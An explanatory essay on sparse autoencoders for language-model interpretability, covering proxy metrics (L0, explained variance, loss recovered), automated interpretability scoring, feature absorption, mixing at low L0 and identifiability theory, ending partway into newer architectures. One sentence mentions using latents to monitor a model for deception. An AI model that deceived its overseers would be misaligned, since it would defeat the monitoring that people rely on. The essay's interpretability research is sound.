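# Whether Proxy Metrics Predict the Interpretability and Usefulness of Sparse Dictionaries

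## What dictionaries are and what the proxy metrics measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large learned set called its dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models. They hope that each direction will stand for one property that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "a closing bracket is due". Nobody has a list of the properties that a language model represents, so researchers can't check a dictionary against one. Instead, they score dictionaries by proxy metrics, which they can compute without labels. The main ones are how few directions a dictionary uses at a time and how accurately it reconstructs the activations. Researchers disagree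 about whether good scores on these metrics go with directions that people can understand and use.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to study such a layer is to collect the texts that activate a given neuron, but these texts often have no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

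One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a tiny network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When every feature was active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

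Superposition causes interference between features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. A threshold can remove a false signal that small. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, their sum points exactly along the feature between them. The vector then reads 0.62 for that absent feature and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. Superposition therefore helps only when features are rarely active together.

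A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the assumed regime, in which far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features. It also notes that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. A method that looks for directions can at best capture these features only in pieces.

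"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and used the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Early papers used the word both for what the model represents and for what the SAE learns. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs, calls the learned units latents and keeps "feature" for the hypothesised property inside the model. The distinction matters here because the question is how well the latents match the features.

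### How an SAE encodes and decodes an activation

If each activation vector really is a sum of a few directions out of a great many, the task is to find the directions from the vectors alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write the standard network as follows. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

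and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The matrix $W_E$ takes $x$ to a much longer vector, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of the result $h$ is the activation of one latent. The columns of $W_D$ are the dictionary: the decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, adds the columns up with a constant $b_D$, and so arrives at the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

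$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by $\lambda$, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Researchers would rather penalize the *number* of active latents, but that count changes in whole-number steps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the standard SAE uses the sum instead. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fixed the length of the dictionary vectors because the network could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by making activations small and vectors long. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, and later architectures remove it, for instance by keeping only the *k* largest latents.

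Width, the number of directions in the dictionary, varies widely. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The encoder–decoder form has lasted, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines SAEs in essentially the same way.

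No term in the training loss measures meaning. The SAE receives unlabeled activation vectors, and in this standard form it receives no information about how the model later uses them.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, $\mathbb{E}_x\lVert h(x)\rVert_0$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. A lower L0 means a sparser description. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80 uses about half a percent of its dictionary to describe a typical token.

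For fidelity the simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ over many tokens. Its size depends on the size of the activations, which can differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so researchers usually divide it by the error that they would make by guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$ every time. One minus that ratio is the explained variance:

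$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}.$$

A score of 0 is no better than the constant guess and 1 is perfect.

Explained variance treats all variation alike, whether or not the model uses it. A more informative check is to run the model with the activation at the chosen layer replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The two measures can disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable explained variance for SAEs on different parts of a layer, but SAEs on the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) consistently worsened the model's predictions more. They suspect this is because everything later in the network depends on the residual stream, whereas a single sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

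Papers often turn the damage into a fraction, the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's prediction loss (cross-entropy), $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it (zero-ablation). The score is 0 if the reconstruction raises the loss as much as zeros do, and 1 if it leaves the loss unchanged.

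Take an invented model with an intact loss of 3.0, a spliced-in loss of 3.2 and a zero-ablation loss of 12. Then

$$\frac{3.2 - 12}{3.0 - 12} = \frac{-8.8}{-9.0} \approx 0.978.$$

The score is close to perfect even though a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 is a sizeable harm. It increases the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, from about 20 to about 24.5. The score is high because zeroing the activation damages the model far more. If the zero-ablation loss had been 5, the same damage would have scored 0.90.

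Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the formula, but with the reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. They prefer the compute figure for this reason. Earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with their reconstruction, and perplexity rose from 25 to 40. With the invented zero-ablation loss of 12, this would still count as about 0.95 of the loss recovered.

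The baseline also depends on the choice of layer. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main dictionary, on one sublayer of a one-layer model, and 94.5% for a much wider and less sparse one. These figures should not be used with Gao's 98.2% to rank the dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues also warned that features probably have a long tail, so that each additional portion of the loss takes more features to explain than the previous one.

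### Drawing and reading the frontier

Sparsity trades off against fidelity, because reconstruction improves when more latents are allowed per token. A single pair of L0 and reconstruction error values is therefore little evidence about a training method, since a lower error may only reflect a higher L0.

The usual remedy is to plot a curve. Lieberum and colleagues fixed the width of the dictionary, trained several SAEs with different values of the penalty $\lambda$, and plotted each one as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and the rise in the model's loss on the vertical axis. The points trace the sparsity–fidelity frontier, which is the best reconstruction that the method reaches at each L0. Points closer to the bottom left are better. (If the vertical axis shows explained variance or loss recovered, higher is better, so the best points are closer to the top left.) To compare two architectures,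 a reader checks which curve shows the smaller rise in loss at a given L0. If one curve is better at every L0, its architecture is better on this test. If the curves cross, the answer depends on the L0 that the user needs.

Dictionaries must also have equal width for the comparison to be fair. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary loosens the bottleneck, so it reaches a low error more easily.

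The curve does not determine which point to choose. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a bend in theirs, where extra latents would suddenly stop helping, but found a smooth slope. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, though they said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

### Interpretability and usefulness

People almost always want low L0 and low error for the sake of interpretability or usefulness. A dictionary is *interpretable* to the extent that people can say what its latents respond to. It is *useful* to the extent that it helps with a task, such as finding the parts of a model behind some behaviour, removing a piece of knowledge, or flagging a certain topic. Bricken and colleagues hoped that interpretability would lead to usefulness. If people could interpret when a latent fires and what it does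 downstream, and if the latents together explained much of the layer, they could monitor the network and change its behaviour in predictable ways.

Interpretability and usefulness can differ, though. In one of Cunningham's dictionaries, one of the first five latents is for the letter "W" and words that begin with it. This latent is easy to describe, but it is hard to think of a task that needs it. Conversely, a few latents that are hard to describe might still carry the information a classifier needs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists interpretability and utility separately in its subtitle, along with recoverability, which is roughly whether a dictionary has found the features that are really there.

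Usefulness needs a task to measure it on. Interpretability needs a reader, and a dictionary with thousands or millions of latents needs more reading than people can do. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the reading to a language model, and OpenAI released the resulting explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE latents. For each latent it runs like this:

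1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the latent's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick out the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 together with the numbers, and ask for a description of what makes the latent fire.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it guess the activation on each token of ten other fragments, five that activate the latent strongly and five random ones in which its activation varies at all.
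4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the true activations. That correlation is the automated interpretability score.

Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent that was active in fewer than 20 of the fragments, so the rarest latents got no score.

Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler test, close to one in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A language model again writes a description from activating texts. A judge model then sees 14 unlabelled sequences in shuffled order: two with the latent's strongest activations, two more drawn with a preference for strong activations, and ten random ones. The judge picks the sequences that should activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score. This takes less compute than guessing token by token. But if none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, a judge that always answers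 "none of them" is right on ten out of fourteen, or 71%. So a score of 0.75 on this test is much less impressive than a correlation of 0.75 on the older one.

Both versions can give a high score to a description that is too broad, because random text contains few near misses. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the description "stop" scored highly for a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked GPT-4's explanations in the Bills data more strictly. Even among the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scoring, the neuron fired in only 64% of the cases where the explanation implied it would.

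### Why the field settled on these proxies

Karvonen and colleagues give the simplest reason that researchers optimise sparsity and fidelity, which is that language models come without labels for their internal features. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single metric to guide their work but found none satisfactory. They instead used a combination that included reconstruction error, how often latents fired, toy models with known features, and manual inspection.

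Another reason to use proxy metrics is that they are quick to compute. L0 and reconstruction error can be measured during training with almost no extra computation. On a single consumer graphics card, Karvonen and colleagues needed about nine minutes per SAE for the basic sparsity and fidelity measures. Their slowest test, which checks whether a dictionary keeps different facts apart, took 45 minutes, plus another 45 minutes of set-up. More direct measures can be too expensive to be practical. One example is to replace a layer's activations with those that a language model predicts from the written descriptions of the latents, which shows how much of the layer the descriptions explain. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents and a single text of 4,096 tokens.

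Early results were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues had a blinded rater, one of the authors, score 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons on how well a single explanation fitted them. They counted scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and the median range for latents scored 12. In another test, a language model used descriptions of latents and neurons to predict which next tokens each makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. The samples were small, and Bricken and colleagues had excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents as dead or almost never active, but neither is likely to explain a gap this large.

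Cunningham and colleagues had a more mixed result. They compared automated scores for SAE latents with those for single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored far higher than the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had hardly any lead, which may mean that the dictionaries were worse there or only that language models have trouble describing late-layer latents. They also tested whether the latents were useful for changing which name the larger Pythia-410M would fill in to complete a sentence. They needed to edit fewer latents than PCA components to get the same effect, and a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

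So there was good early evidence that sparse codes beat neurons, and some evidence that the sparsity itself was responsible. The later architectures raised the narrower question of how one SAE compares with another. The early papers contain little evidence on this, and the closest thing to a test is not reassuring. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the dictionary size, larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but the average latent was about as interpretable as before. (They held the penalty fixed rather than L0, so the comparison is loose.) Gao and colleagues wrote that improving the frontier is not the end goal, and Karvonen and colleagues call a good frontier necessary but not sufficient. Yet Karvonen and colleagues also report that most work on better SAEs has mainly checked whether reconstruction improves at a given sparsity. That practice depends on the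 inference that if one SAE reconstructs the activations with less error than another at equal L0, its latents also capture the model's features better and people will find them easier to understand and use.

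## How the proxies can improve while the features get worse

Lower reconstruction error at equal L0 does not guarantee better latents. Any change that lowers the error or the sparsity penalty without raising the other improves the training loss, even if it makes the latents worse. This makes a Goodhart effect possible, in which a proxy becomes a worse guide to its target once people optimise it. Examples with one or two invented features can show how this happens, and researchers have found some of the same faults in dictionaries trained on language models.

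### A latent for every direction

Gao and colleagues describe the most extreme case in a footnote. Suppose that an SAE may use only one latent per token but has an unlimited dictionary. Any activation vector $x$ is a length times a direction:

$$x = \lVert x \rVert \cdot \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

If the dictionary has a unit vector for every direction, the SAE can reconstruct $x$ exactly by activating only the vector that points along $x$, at strength $\lVert x \rVert$. L0 is then 1 and the error is 0, which is the best possible tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. But the dictionary contains no information about the model, and it would score just as well on any other model with activations of the same dimension.

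A finite dictionary can come close to this in low dimensions. If the nearest dictionary vector lies at an angle $\theta$ from $x$, the best reconstruction with that one latent has a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ times the squared length of $x$. In a plane, 100 evenly spaced directions keep $\theta$ within 1.8° and the squared error within 0.1% of the squared length. Suppose the plane contained two perpendicular features that were often active together. The true dictionary would use two latents on tokens where both were active, while the 100 arbitrary directions would use one and reconstruct $x$ almost as accurately.

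However, the number of directions required grows exponentially with the dimension. A dictionary would need more than $10^{380}$ vectors to cover every direction in the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small with at most 10% error. This overstates the requirement because real activations don't fill the space evenly. Still, the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 had about 2,500 training tokens per latent, so it couldn't have stored them one by one.

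Gao and colleagues note that, with their initialization, an infinitely wide SAE is already optimal before any training. An SAE can therefore gain reconstruction accuracy from width without finding any features, which can make comparisons between widths misleading. Reconstruction can also be accurate without useful features when L0 approaches the dimension of the activations. An SAE with one latent for each coordinate axis and one for its negative reconstructs every vector exactly, with at most 768 latents active at a time in GPT-2 small, but those latents are only the raw axes that SAEs are meant to improve on.

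Researchers can avoid both extremes if they compare dictionaries of equal width at a small L0. That doesn't protect them from absorption or mixing.

### Absorption

Suppose a model represents a parent concept, such as "starts with S", and a child concept, such as the word "short", that is active only when the parent is. The parent is active on 10% of tokens and the child on 4%. A dictionary with a separate latent for each averages 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 active latents per token. If the child's latent instead represents both concepts together, and the parent's latent fires only when the child is absent, the two latents fire on 4% and 6% of tokens, for an average of 0.10. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is 29% lower, but the "starts with S" latent no longer responds to "short".

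Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault feature absorption and proved that the training loss rewards it. Let $f_1$ (the parent) and $f_2$ (the child) be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $\delta$ between 0 and 1 be the degree of absorption. The latents' encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ are

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

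When only the parent is present, $x = f_1$, the two latents have activations 1 and 0, and the output is $f_1$. When both are present, $x = f_1 + f_2$, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the output is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every $\delta$. But the expected sum of the activations, which the penalty in the standard loss charges for, is

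$$0.04\,(2-\delta) + 0.06 = 0.14 - 0.04\,\delta.$$

Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a steady slope to follow. (L0 itself drops only at $\delta = 1$, when the parent's latent goes silent on the child's tokens.)

The result still holds if both dictionary vectors must have length 1. This matters because the proof lets $d_2$ grow longer than 1, and long dictionary vectors are a known way to lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. With both lengths fixed at 1, the child's activation rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the expected sum at full absorption is $0.04\sqrt{2} + 0.06 \approx 0.117$, still below 0.14.

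Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) fired only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and left the other two features intact. Absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired when both were present, but at only 0.67 of its normal strength.

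The example of "short" comes from a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent in this SAE fires on most tokens starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but another latent, which responds to variants of that word, does. The second latent's direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information. Chanin and colleagues switched off latents one at a time and found that this one had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the first letter of "short". The effect vanished when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before switching it off, so the latent was supplying the first-letter information.

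To measure absorption more widely, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that predicts the letter from the whole activation vector. They counted tokens on which the probe was correct, none of the letter's own latents fired, and one other latent encoded the letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The count is probably too low, since it ignores cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. The rate rose with wider dictionaries and with lower L0. A wider dictionary lowers reconstruction error, and a lower L0 means greater sparsity, so in both cases a proxy improves as absorption gets worse.

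The absorbed dictionary has lost no information, and a person who knew all the exceptions could add the relevant latents back together, but people don't have a list of the exceptions. They usually interpret a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, which can't include texts where it wrongly fails to activate. The automated score is unlikely to reveal the problem either, because a handful of random sequences will rarely contain the word "short". Absorption is most serious when a latent has to detect every case, such as when monitoring a model for deception.

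### Mixing when L0 is too low

Absorption improves sparsity without changing reconstruction. Reconstruction can also improve at the same sparsity because the latents are wrong.

In a simple example, two perpendicular features of length 1, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each active alone on 10% of tokens and active together on 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token, whichever fits best. One possible dictionary contains the true features, $\{f_1, f_2\}$. Another replaces $f_1$ with the direction halfway between the features, $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

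| Active features | Probability | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $f_2$ only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.2 | 0.05 |

When both features are active, the true dictionary can reconstruct only one of them, while the mixed latent points exactly along their sum. When $f_1$ is active alone, the mixed latent still activates and returns $(f_1+f_2)/2$, which includes only half of $f_1$ and wrongly adds half of $f_2$. This error is smaller than the true dictionary's error when both features are active, and it occurs on fewer tokens, so the mixed dictionary has much lower error on average. Both dictionaries have an L0 of 0.4, but explained variance is 52% for the true dictionary and 88% for the mixed one.

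Training would find this solution even from a perfect start. If the first latent tilts by an angle $\varphi$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, the expected error is

$$0.1\sin^2\varphi + 0.2\,(1-\sin 2\varphi),$$

which falls as soon as $\varphi$ leaves zero. The minimum is about 0.044, at a tilt of 38°.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, proved a general version for any number of perpendicular features. If some tokens have more active features than the SAE has latents available for them, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected squared error, because a slight change to one latent lowers that error.

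They then trained SAEs on artificial data to see if this happens. The smaller of their two setups had five features, with an average of two active at once. One feature, $f_0$, tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They started another SAE at the correct solution but held its L0 to 1.8. It drifted away until the latents for the other four features each contained some of $f_0$. When they made $f_0$ tend *not* to occur with the others, those latents picked up a negative amount of it. In a language model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry contains a bit of "not Harry Potter" because the two topics rarely appear together.

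The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. It requires only that features sometimes occur together, and it implies that latents pick up positive amounts of each other's features. In the experiments, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation, and uncorrelated features didn't mix. This is likely because the theorem covers SAEs without bias terms, while the trained SAEs had them. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every token, and then including that feature in a latent helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires. So the experiments support the slightly narrower claim that a low L0 mixes *correlated* features, though such features are very common in language.

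The larger setup had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, higher than the 2.73 of the trained SAE with the wrong latents.

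They repeated this comparison across a range of L0 values and plotted the usual frontier. The correct dictionary had higher error than the trained one whenever L0 was below the true value, even at an L0 of 1 or 2, where the trained latents hardly resembled the true features. A researcher whose method found exactly the right features, but who tested it at too low an L0, would see it do worse on this plot and would probably abandon it.

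The damage is also hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the right features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

The evidence is less direct for language models because nobody knows their true features or true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They tested them with sparse probing, which trains a classifier for a labelled concept on only a few of the most relevant latents. Across more than 100 concepts, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 and fell at lower values. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 under 100, and they conclude that these SAEs are too sparse.

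The drop in probing doesn't prove that the latents are mixed. An SAE with perfectly clean latents and an L0 of 10 would also do badly on many probes, because the latent for the concept would often not be among the top ten. But at low L0 the dictionary vectors also became more similar to each other, as they did in the artificial data, which would be expected if many latents had picked up the same extra features. Together the two results make mixing a plausible explanation. The figure of 200 is much less certain, since it comes from a few layers of two small models.

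### Equal scores, different information

Two sets of latent activations can also have equal error and equal L0 but preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for linear readouts. A readout here is a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights) fitted to the original activations to predict a label. To test what the reconstruction preserves, one refits the readout to it and checks whether the predictions change.

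The proof needs only two tokens. Let their activations be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the dictionary consist of the two axes. One set of latent activations reconstructs the tokens as $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the other as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. Each uses one latent per token and has a total squared error of 0.25. Now fit a readout, with $\lambda = 0.5$, for a label that is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. If the first token's activation has length $t$, the prediction for it is

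$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + 2\lambda},$$

which is 0.5 for the original activations. It is also 0.5 for the second reconstruction, but about 0.69 for the first. For a label that marks the second token, the situation is reversed. Each reconstruction is perfect for one label and distorted for the other, and neither proxy registers the difference. Deshpande's Proposition 1 is that such pairs exist for every positive $\lambda$.

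This result is weaker than those on absorption and mixing because both reconstructions use the same dictionary, so neither has better features, and the reconstructions are equally good when averaged over labels. The proposition shows that error and L0 together do not determine what a user can read from an SAE's output.

Real SAEs have this freedom too. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. The two SAEs in each pair differed only in that one had an extra loss term penalising changes in the readouts. The extra term reduced the average distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%, while L0 stayed almost the same and reconstruction error was, if anything, slightly lower. The SAE trained with the extra term was clearly better on about two thirds of randomly chosen targets, and the standard one was clearly better on about a tenth. The gain didn't carry over to individual latents, though. In one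 pair of SAEs for another small model, Pythia-160M, classifiers that could use only five latents did slightly worse when the SAE was trained with the extra term.

### When the true dictionary is identifiable

This raises the question of when the activations determine the true dictionary, which mathematicians studied long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for more consistent features in SAEs, adopts their definition that a dictionary is identifiable if a learner can recover it from the data up to the order and scaling of its vectors.

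It helps to start with the easier problem, in which the dictionary is known and only the activations of its latents are missing. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition. The *spark* of a dictionary $D$ is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero. If at most $m$ latents are active at once and

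$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m,$$

then the activations are unique. The reason is short. If two different sets of activations gave the same vector, their difference would be a weighted sum of at most $2m$ dictionary vectors that equals zero, and the condition says there is no such sum.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions fails this test for $m = 2$. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the pentagon's spark is 3 and only representations that use a single feature are guaranteed to be unique. This is why two features that aren't neighbours could add up to a false third one.

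Real activations are noisy, and then a stronger condition is necessary. A common one limits the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its vectors. The standard guarantee holds for

$$m < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, this covers only five active latents, far fewer than any SAE for a language model uses. The condition is stricter than necessary, since a code can be unique without meeting it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions. It adds that an SAE's encoder, which is just one matrix multiplication and a threshold, may be too weak to find the right activations even when the dictionary is known.

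In practice the dictionary is also unknown, which makes the problem much harder. According to *Position*, identifiability then depends on the structure of the dictionary and the process that decides which features are active. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that most theorems assume a particular process and prove recovery under it. Many of them are also local. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2018 theorem by Wu and Yu, under which the true dictionary is a local optimum as long as the number of active features is at most of order $1/\mu^2$. For $\mu = 0.1$ that limit is of order 100 rather than five, which is much more encouraging. But a local result only means that training won't leave the true dictionary once it is there.

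The parent and child concepts show why the process matters. Since the child never appears alone, the two features produce only two kinds of activation, $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. The dictionary $\{f_1, f_2\}$ explains these with up to two latents per token, while $\{f_1, f_1+f_2\}$ explains them equally well with one. Nothing in the activations favours the first dictionary, and a preference for sparsity favours the second. To conclude that the model treats the child as a separate direction, a researcher would need other evidence, such as how later layers use it, rather than more data of the same kind.

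*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, for SAEs and several similar methods, the optimisation has solutions with zero reconstruction error that don't recover interpretable features. It also proves that hierarchies among concepts produce absorption at partial minima. An SAE can settle at these points because training can't improve them by changing only the encoder or only the decoder.

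### Whether a moderate L0 is enough

One could reasonably reply that people train SAEs with a sensible width and a moderate L0, where the proxies might still be good guides even if they fail at extreme settings.

There is real support for this. In the artificial data of *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE trained for nothing but reconstruction found all 50 features when its L0 was right. Another common type of SAE, which sets its own firing threshold for each latent, ended up near the right L0 for a wide range of penalties. Gao and colleagues had several other measures of quality, including whether any single latent tracks a known concept, and these generally improved with width until L0 came close to the dimension of the activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* mentions a proof that, if features are sparse enough, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the loss.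 Deshpande also showed that a small enough error limits the harm to every readout, provided that the activations and their reconstruction stay bounded in size. (The limit can be loose. In the example with two tokens it allows a distortion of about 1.56, and the actual value is 0.037.)

But the reply works only if the moderate range contains the true L0 and researchers can tell where it is. They can't tell from the frontier, since Cunningham and colleagues found no bend in it. Other evidence on Gemma 2 2B is inconsistent. Sparse probing peaked near an L0 of 200 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, while in *A is for Absorption* the cleanest latents for first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The tasks and the types of SAE differ, and Chanin and colleagues warn against reading an optimal L0 from their first-letter plots,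 since it varied from letter to letter. But that variation is also a problem for the reply, because it suggests that no single L0 suits all latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the same, because some latents looked cleaner in an SAE with an L0 of 750 than in one with an L0 of 200, while others looked worse. There are methods for estimating a good L0, but they use information that isn't on the frontier.

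The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6, and even at that L0 the latents contained traces of the features that had no latent of their own. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we can't tell whether a given dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features.

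A moderate L0 doesn't prevent absorption either. An SAE never reconstructs a language model's activations perfectly, so even with a fixed L0 it gains by absorbing a parent feature, because it can use the freed latent to reduce error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues concluded from their tests that changing the width or the sparsity isn't enough to solve the problem. Someone who relies on the proxies therefore has to assume either that the important features don't form hierarchies or that the exceptions don't matter for the task.

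The reply is weakest for the most common comparison, between two architectures at the same width and L0. It assumes that the architecture with the lower error achieved it by capturing features better, not by mixing them more effectively. Gao and colleagues' results don't establish this, because they mainly show that wider dictionaries do better within one family of SAEs. A large gap in error may still be informative, for instance when one SAE has plainly failed to train. But if two competent architectures differ by a few percent at an L0 of 50, and the true L0 is nearer 200, the artificial data suggest that the worse dictionary could have the lower error.

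## What new architectures gained in reconstruction and what they did to features

Between April 2024 and March 2025, researchers published at least five new SAE architectures. Four of them, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, reach lower reconstruction error than the standard SAE at a given L0. The fifth, the Matryoshka SAE, has slightly higher error but much less absorption. Most of the researchers also checked whether people or language models could interpret the new latents, so their papers contain some direct evidence on whether lower error at a given L0 comes with more interpretable latents.

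### How the encoders select latents

Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs keep the linear decoder of the standard SAE and change how the encoder decides which latents are active. The encoder first computes a number for each latent, called its pre-activation. The standard SAE keeps every positive pre-activation, because it uses ReLU. TopK keeps the *k* largest on each token. BatchTopK pools a whole batch of tokens and keeps the largest pre-activations in the pool, with an average of *k* per token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and keeps whatever exceeds it. (A Gated SAE ends up with the same kind of threshold but learns it differently.)

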